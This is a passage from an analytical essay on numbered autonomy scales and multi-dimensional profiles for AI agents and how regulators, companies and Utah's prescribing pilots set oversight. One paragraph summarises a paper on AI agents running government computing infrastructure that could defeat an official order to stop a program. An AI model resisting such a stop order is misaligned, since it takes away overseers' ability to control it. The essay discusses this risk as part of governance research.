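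People also move between roles during a task. Osmani describes an Anthropic study of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which experienced users were more likely both to approve actions automatically and to interrupt. Automatic approval suggests a higher autonomy level, but the interruptions suggest that these users were still closely involved. In a larger analysis of about 400,000 sessions, people made around 70 per cent of the planning decisions, while Claude did around 80 per cent of the execution. On average, planning resembled Feng and colleagues' level 1 and execution resembled level 3 or 4, though individual sessions may fit one level better.

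Users may not know which role they have. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what agents could do and what their own role was. Some misunderstood when they needed to take over. A label naming the user's role could help them if it changed on screen whenever the role did.

### The calculator agent as a test of nesting

Readers can recover the answers to SAE's five questions from its level number because the levels are cumulative. For an agent, we might ask whether it works without supervision and whether it can change anything in the outside world. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent runs all day unsupervised but can't change anything in the outside world. An agent with many tools may be able to change things there but keep stopping for feedback. Each agent gets a yes where the other gets a no, so a scale that covers both supervision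 and reach can't preserve the answers in one number.

The calculator agent is imaginary, but Cihon and colleagues rated two applications that differ in a similar way. AutoTx never consults its user, but it has preset tools and runs in a container. GPT-Academic always does, but it can run any code and has access to the internet and its host machine.

Their ratings of ten applications show how common this is. In 18 of the 45 possible pairs, one application is at least as autonomous as the other on all five attributes and more autonomous on at least one. Two pairs are identical, and the other 25 have no clear order. Unreliable ratings could explain some of those 25, since the raters agreed least about actions and observability, but 11 of them still have no clear order when those two attributes are left out. The sample is small and covers one framework, so the proportion could be different elsewhere.

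Supporters of a single number can reply that a scale of user roles only needs the roles to be in order and can leave out reach. Feng and colleagues' roles mostly are in order. A level 4 user approves actions and deals with obstacles. A level 3 user also gives advice, a level 2 user can do all of this and take over the work, and a level 1 user directs the whole job. These roles nest as neatly as SAE's answers, with more human involvement at each step down. The calculator agent goes at level 5, or at level 4 if it can ask for help.

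This reply works for Feng and colleagues' scale but not for Soder and colleagues', which sets the level by both control and access. The calculator agent belongs near the top of the latter scale for control and near the bottom for access. A court would have to decide which mattered more before it could use the level to assign liability.

The experienced Claude Code users are a harder case, because they approve less and interrupt more. An agent that never asked its user anything but let them edit its work at any time would combine level 2's takeover control with level 5's lack of requests. Feng and colleagues could handle this by defining the level only by what the agent must ask for, and treating the user's power to interrupt separately. Their scale would then be properly ordered, but it would measure something narrower than the "user involvement" in their definition.

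Even a perfectly ordered scale of roles is useful only for questions about roles. An employer can use it to predict how much staff time an agent will need, and a developer can use it to decide which controls to build. But a law that used level 5 as its threshold for dangerous agents would cover the calculator agent and miss an agent that can empty a bank account after one careless click.

### Adoption by late 2026

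No government or formal standards body appears to have adopted a numbered autonomy scale for general-purpose AI agents by late 2026. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains, but it doesn't number or define those levels. In January 2026, Reavis was still asking Cloud Security Alliance members whether the organisation's proposal was worth developing.

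Cihon and colleagues cite 2005 guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that described levels of autonomy for unmanned systems using factors such as mission complexity and the difficulty of the environment. Those levels depend on more than the human's role, so they would have the same problem with the calculator agent.

The lack of an official scale is easier to fix than the lack of a single task or a fixed human role. Few companies or laws depend on any of these scales yet, so switching should be easy, as it was when SAE published the first edition of its scale. An agency could choose a scale for one kind of agent and require companies to name that scale whenever they state a level.

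A single-number scale for AI agents needs levels that don't depend on particular products. O'Reilly's *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code* describes the first four of Yegge's eight stages as increasingly sophisticated uses of a code editor, and the last four as the use of coding agents. Yegge introduced the stages in January 2026 together with Gas Town, his software for developers at stages 7 and 8. By August, he reported that Gas Town had worked brilliantly with earlier versions of Anthropic's Opus model but "fell apart at the seams" with Opus 4.7 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Levels defined by who plans, approves and can interrupt are more likely to remain usable as products change.

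## Whether regulators can work with a many-sided profile

A profile can distinguish a harmless agent that nobody supervises from a closely supervised one with access to a company's bank account. The usual objection is that officials can't govern with a profile, because they have to either approve a product or refuse it, and four separate ratings don't determine which. Two proposals from 2025 are detailed enough to test this objection.

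### Four grades for each agent

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an agent from computer science and draws four properties from them. It grades each property from 0 to 5, where 0 means the system lacks it.

| Dimension | Grade 1 | Grade 3 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Does one task by itself, with direct oversight of the rest | Does most tasks by itself, but needs human input on critical decisions | Does everything without oversight |
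| Efficacy | Has small effects inside a simulation | Has small effects in the physical world, for example | Has almost complete control of a physical environment |
| Goal complexity | Pursues one goal directly | Breaks a goal into subgoals | Generates its own goals |
| Generality | Masters one task, such as a single game | Works in several fields that need different abilities | Can do every kind of human cognitive work |

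The autonomy scale is an adaptation of SAE's driving levels. Efficacy is close to reach, but it also depends on how much the agent's surroundings matter to human life. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then graded four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
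| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Only three of the six pairs among AlphaGo, ChatGPT, Claude and Waymo's car have a clear order. Claude is at least as high as AlphaGo and ChatGPT on every dimension, and Waymo's car is higher than AlphaGo on all four. But the car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude, while Claude can do more kinds of work, so ranking those two requires deciding which difference matters more.

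A regulator may not have to rank the dimensions, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel connect each one with a different precaution. Autonomy affects how much supervision an agent needs, from periodic review at grade 1 to continuous monitoring at grade 4. Efficacy affects what safety measures and impact assessments the developer should carry out. Goal complexity affects how to test the agent. Testers can compare a document summary with one that a person wrote, but they can't check a long-term plan as easily. Generality affects whether rules for one industry are enough.

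An agency could attach a separate duty to each dimension without combining the grades. With one threshold for each of the four dimensions, it would need only four rules, and every agent would fall into one of 2⁴ = 16 packages of duties. This works well for monitoring and testing, which a company can do in any combination, but not for a licence, which the agency either grants or refuses.

The profile also contains a combined score, efficacy, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derive from two simpler ratings, the size of an agent's effects and the kind of environment it works in. The environment can be simulated, "mediated" (where the agent affects the world only through people) or physical.

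| Effects | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Each step down or to the right adds one, so an agent with complete control of a simulation gets the same grade as one with small effects in the physical world. This treats the steps on two ordinal scales as equal and interchangeable, the kind of arithmetic Stevens warned about. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grades as heuristics and say the weights may need adjusting. But an official who sees only "efficacy 3" can't tell which of the three combinations produced it.

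Some software agents don't fit any of the table's categories. An agent that transfers money through a bank's software, for example, isn't working in a simulation, acting through a person, or handling a physical object. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets a 3 because it works mainly through people but can also act more directly through connections to other software. The scale doesn't clearly separate these two ways of acting. For agents that buy things or change databases, that distinction matters more than the one between software and robots.

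Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that choosing and validating measurements for each dimension is still a large task. They also note that new tools, memory or a new setting can change an agent's profile. They recommend reassessing agents regularly in each setting, much as an autonomy certificate would need renewing after a significant change.

### Who decides, who supervises and who is responsible

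Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, propose tracking how a system changes over time along three dimensions. Decision authority is how far the system, rather than a person, makes the final decision. Process autonomy is how far it runs without supervision. Accountability is how people and organisations share responsibility for the results.

The distinction between process autonomy and decision authority is useful. A program that checks every card payment for fraud can run all day without supervision but leave a bank employee to decide whether to block a payment. Such a program has high process autonomy and little decision authority. If the bank lets the program block payments itself, the program's decision authority rises while its process autonomy stays the same.

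A system's authority can also rise without any change to the software or the rules. In one of Engin and Hand's examples, a hospital introduces a system that only advises doctors, but the doctors come to trust it so much that they rarely overrule it. Formally, they still make every decision. A level based on the system's design would stay the same, so a regulator who relied on it would miss the change.

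Engin and Hand suggest that hospitals watch for this by measuring how often doctors overrule the system. Suppose the rate falls from 15 per cent to 1 per cent in two years. The doctors may have stopped checking, or the system may have improved so much that they seldom have reason to disagree. A hospital can't tell which from the rate alone. It could find out more by giving doctors deliberately wrong recommendations in a training exercise and counting how many they catch.

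The proposal includes four examples of thresholds at which oversight should change:

- people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples;
- people can no longer follow how the system works and have to judge its results;
- the system stops giving advice and starts making decisions;
- several systems begin to behave as a group, so checking each one separately isn't enough.

These thresholds partly answer the complaint that profiles give officials nothing to act on. Engin and Hand also suggest that regulators define an acceptable zone on each dimension for each use. A medical triage system, for example, might have high process autonomy as long as a person reviews its decisions. Engin and Hand want these zones to supplement existing categories, such as the risk tiers in the EU's AI Act, not replace them.

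Accountability is harder to fit into a zone than the other two. In Engin and Hand's example of an emergency dispatch system, responsibility is clear at first but later spreads across dispatchers, developers and city managers. A regulator can prefer clear responsibility to diffuse responsibility. But if one arrangement makes the developer responsible and another makes the city responsible, neither has more accountability than the other. These categories have no order, so the regulator has to list the ones it will accept.

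Engin and Hand defend adjustable thresholds with two examples from other fields. Doctors calculate body mass index from height and weight and use cut-offs of 25 and 30 to define "overweight" and "obese". Lenders score borrowers and move the cut-off for a loan as the economy changes. Both examples show that people can build categories on continuous measurements, but both first combine the measurements into one number. An 80-kilogram person has an index of 24.7 if they are 1.80 metres tall and 27.7 if they are 1.70 metres tall, and the doctor compares that single result with the cut-off. So the examples support a published formula with an adjustable threshold at least as much as they support a profile.

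Moving a threshold also creates problems for developers, since an agent designed to stay within this year's zone may fall outside next year's. Engin and Hand compare the problem to a statistical model that reacts to random noise, and recommend changing categories only when systems have changed substantially. They don't say how large a change would count as substantial.

### Does an agency have to consider 625 profiles?

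Risk often depends on combinations of properties, which is a reason to keep the ratings separate. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) examines how AI agents running a government's computing infrastructure could defeat an official order to stop a program. It describes autonomy along five dimensions: how long the agent's tasks last, how many kinds of action it can take, how open its environment is, how much authority it has, and whether it can create other agents. Because risk comes from combinations of these, the paper avoids a single level "except where a deployment framework defines one".

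Yet Sahoo and Shenk label the agents in their own scenarios A0 to A4. An A1 agent carries out pre-approved transactions within narrow quotas, using credentials that soon expire. An A3 agent changes live systems and delegates parts of its work. They say their threat requires some functions at A3 or A4. Each label is a convenient shorthand for a typical combination of properties, but no label fits an agent with A1's narrow quotas and A3's power to delegate.

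Four dimensions with five grades each give 625 profiles, or 6⁴ = 1,296 if each dimension also includes a zero grade, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's do. No agency could write a separate policy for each profile.

But a rule doesn't have to list every profile it covers. Suppose an agency requires a licence for any agent graded 3 or higher on both autonomy and efficacy. Three grades qualify on each of those dimensions, and all five qualify on the other two, so this one-sentence rule covers 3 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 225 profiles. An official applying it needs to check only two grades. Like NHTSA's crash-reporting order, the licence requirement has several conditions but is still a rule in Kaplow's sense.

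Measurement is a more serious problem than counting. Suppose two inspectors agree on any one grade 80 per cent of the time, and their disagreements on different dimensions are independent. They will agree on all four grades in a profile only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴), but on both grades in the licensing rule 64 per cent of the time (0.8²). They will agree on the licensing decision even more often, because two different grades, such as 4 and 5, can both be above the threshold.

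A profile can have many dimensions without every law using all of them. An agency should use a dimension in a rule only if inspectors can measure it consistently, at least near the threshold. Efficacy may be hard to measure consistently, since Cihon and colleagues' raters agreed less about an agent's actions than about how often it consulted a person.

### Three agents with the same total

An agency that wants a single number could add up the grades. Three invented agents show what it would lose.

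Agent A tests trading strategies in a simulated market, and a person steps in only when something unusual happens. Agent B controls a warehouse arm that picks, packs and stacks boxes while an operator stays ready to take over. Agent C opens and closes the irrigation valves on a farm and consults the farmer only about critical decisions.

| Agent | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Sum | Highest grade | Autonomy and efficacy both at least 3? |
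|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 | No |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 3 | No |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 3 | Yes |

If the agency regulates by the sum, it has to treat all three alike. If it regulates by the highest grade and sets the threshold at 4, it catches only A, which can't affect anything outside its simulation. If it asks whether autonomy and efficacy are both at least 3, it catches only C, which can flood a field before anyone looks.

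The agency has the same facts in each case, and only the rule for combining the grades differs. If it adds the grades, it assumes that a low grade on one dimension offsets a high grade on another. If it uses the highest grade, it assumes that one worrying property is enough by itself. If it requires two high grades, it assumes that the danger comes from having both. All three assumptions are coherent, but someone who publishes only "8" or "4" has already chosen one, and readers can't tell which from the number.

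The choice also affects what developers do. Suppose the agency requires a licence for any agent with a sum above 8. B's owner could restrict the arm to packing, which lowers its generality from 2 to 1, and have the operator step in only for critical decisions, which raises its autonomy from 2 to 3. B would then have the same profile as C, and its sum would still be 8. The owner would not need a licence, even though a machine with physical effects would be under less supervision. Under the rule about autonomy and efficacy, the same change would require a licence.

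Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its abilities are significantly limited and its behaviour is reliably aligned with what people want. A single total could not express this advice, because the acceptable level of autonomy depends on the agent's other properties.

Publishing a profile lets users choose their own rule for combining the grades, which can be an advantage. A farm insurer worried about flooding and a company worried about the cost of staff supervision can use the same grades for C and combine them differently. With a single number, at least one of them would have to rely on a rule designed for a different problem.

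However, someone still has to choose a rule before approving or refusing an agent. If the agency leaves this to individual inspectors, one may approve C because its sum is moderate and another may refuse it because its valves run without supervision. The developer couldn't have predicted either decision from the profile. If the agency instead publishes the rule about autonomy and efficacy in advance, developers get as clear a threshold as a level would give them, and critics can see and dispute which combination the agency considers dangerous.

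### One scale for ability and another for permission

Companies that already use agents have tried a compromise between a full profile and a single number. They add a few facts to a short scale, as SAE does by pairing a level with an operational design domain. Five levels and three yes-or-no conditions give 5 × 2³ = 40 combinations, compared with 625 for the full profile, and a reviewer can learn the levels and conditions separately.

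Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a version for the oil company ExxonMobil, where the researchers work. They rate what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and what the company allows it to do from A1 to A5:

| Permission | What people do | Least ability required |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Run the agent for each task | C1: recognises patterns or gives results when called |
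| A2 | Take advice from the agent and act on it themselves | C2: reasons well enough to help with decisions |
| A3 | Supervise while the agent carries out a workflow | C3: plans and uses tools for a task that a person defines |
| A4 | Set goals and limits, but don't approve each step | C4: plans and completes open-ended work |
| A5 | Set policies within which the agent decides | C5: can run a whole operation and adapt |

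Reviewers first assess ability, which caps the permission. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and lower the permission if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system. The cap leaves 15 of the 25 possible pairs of ability and permission levels.

One of the company's systems looks for gaps in data from drilling sensors, finds their causes and starts jobs to fill them. Each of its agents is rated C3, but Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4 because the agents can plan and achieve a larger goal together. The company runs it at A3. A badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data, so a person approves the important actions and can reverse them.

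A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is C3, but the company limits it to giving advice, at A2, because a wrong decision about equipment size can't be undone once the equipment is down a well, and interpreting the reports often takes an engineer's judgement.

Separating ability from permission lets the company move a system from A2 to A3, or back again, as its confidence in its repair procedures changes, without reassessing what the system can do. Buying a better language model doesn't automatically give an agent more freedom. By contrast, an agent could rise to a higher level on Feng and colleagues' "assisted evaluation" just by becoming more skilled.

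The cap is less convincing for simple automation. An ordinary spam filter recognises patterns, which makes it C1, so the framework would allow it only A1, with a person running it for each task. Yet people safely leave spam filters running all day. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, but their table of caps makes no exception for scope.

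Zheng and colleagues defend five levels on each scale as enough to distinguish systems while keeping reviews manageable. Their reviewers include lawyers and risk specialists as well as engineers. Zheng and colleagues argue that such a group may apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it. Their evidence is the company's own experience, illustrated by the two systems. They don't report how often different reviewers assigned the same level, and leave that question for later study. They accept that other organisations may need more or fewer levels.

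The two scales also don't show whether a risk is acceptable, which is the hardest question. Reviewers decide that with the company's existing questionnaire, where they weigh harm, reversibility and responsibility against each other. A regulator who saw only "C4, A3" would know that the company had chosen caution, but not what rule it had used.

Zeltser's matrix for security teams records more of that reasoning by setting a separate level for each kind of action within a workflow, not just for the workflow as a whole. For example, an agent that removes phishing emails from employees' mailboxes can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion could permanently destroy a legitimate message. A team could let the agent read messages without approval but require a person to approve deletions.

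The same row of the matrix records when someone can approve, override or reverse the agent's actions, what risk remains, and which events would reopen the decision. Teams need rows only for workflows where an agent's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse, which keeps the matrix shorter than a full inventory. Zeltser also wants teams to enforce each row through their tools' permission settings where they can.

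This is a company policy, not a law, but a regulator could require companies to keep such a table and could inspect it. Many companies would have to start from very little. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which 41 per cent of organisations said they used generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, and 39 per cent said they used it informally, with no policy.

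### How Utah loosens oversight of an AI prescriber

Utah's government has put several conditions of this kind into agreements with companies. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it has to work with the agency that regulates the field to do so.

One agreement lets Nolla Health, a health technology company, use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

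| Stage | Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions every day, after the system has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a sample every week |

Other limits stay the same throughout. The patients are adults in Utah, and the system doesn't treat severe acne. It can only choose from preapproved courses of topical treatment, using photographs of the face and structured medical information.

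A single autonomy level would describe this arrangement poorly. If the physician takes the user's place on Feng and colleagues' scale, they are an approver in stage 1 and an observer in stages 2 and 3. The level would rise from 4 to 5 after the first 100 patients and stay there, even though weekly samples are much lighter oversight than daily reviews. A system that could prescribe any drug to anyone under the same oversight would also be at level 5. Here the fixed list of treatments limits the harm a mistake can cause, which makes it easier to justify removing the need for prior approval.

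The stages also match two of Engin and Hand's thresholds. After stage 1, the system moves from recommending prescriptions to issuing them. In stage 3, people check samples instead of trying to check everything. Utah has therefore shown that officials can write such changes into a legal agreement and set different oversight for each, without grading the system on any dimension.

The number of patients in each stage determines how much officials can learn before they relax oversight. A system that made a serious error with 3 per cent of patients would still have about a 5 per cent chance of making none in the first 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰). A system with an error rate of 0.5 per cent would have about the same chance of making none in 600. A trial of that size may be good enough for acne creams, but it would be a weak test for drugs that can kill.

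Another Utah pilot, in which Legion Health's system renews some psychiatric prescriptions, reduces clinician review only if the system meets set targets. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that a clinician reviews the first 250 requests before anything goes to a pharmacy, and agreement with the system must exceed 98 per cent. Clinicians review the next 1,000 cases after renewal, and agreement must reach 99 per cent before the pilot moves to sampling.

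To pass the first stage, the system can have at most four disagreements with clinicians in 250 cases. A system with a long-run disagreement rate of 3 per cent would pass about 13 per cent of the time. It would almost certainly fail the second stage, where it would average 30 disagreements and the limit is about 10. The larger second sample corrects for much of the luck in the first, although some patients would have received the disputed prescriptions by then. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a clinician who approves prescriptions without thinking gives the system a high score whether or not it is right.

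Utah's method takes a lot of work for each product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla Health twelve months of relief, only for the activities in its proposal, and requires the parties to sign any amendment. The company can't use its terms of service to exclude liability for harm the system causes. These details suit a new and unusual product. In Kaplow's terms, though, Utah is paying to write new rules for each company, which would be expensive for thousands of ordinary office agents. A short scale could help the state decide which agents need an individual agreement.

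Precise conditions haven't prevented disagreement about whether to allow such systems. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter recommending the suspension, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

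Federal law may also require a yes-or-no answer that the stages don't provide. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla Health's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed permission from the US Food and Drug Administration before the pilot began. She also asks whether federal law allows an AI tool to prescribe these treatments. Utah can waive only its own requirements, so a physician's approval of the first 100 prescriptions wouldn't settle either question.
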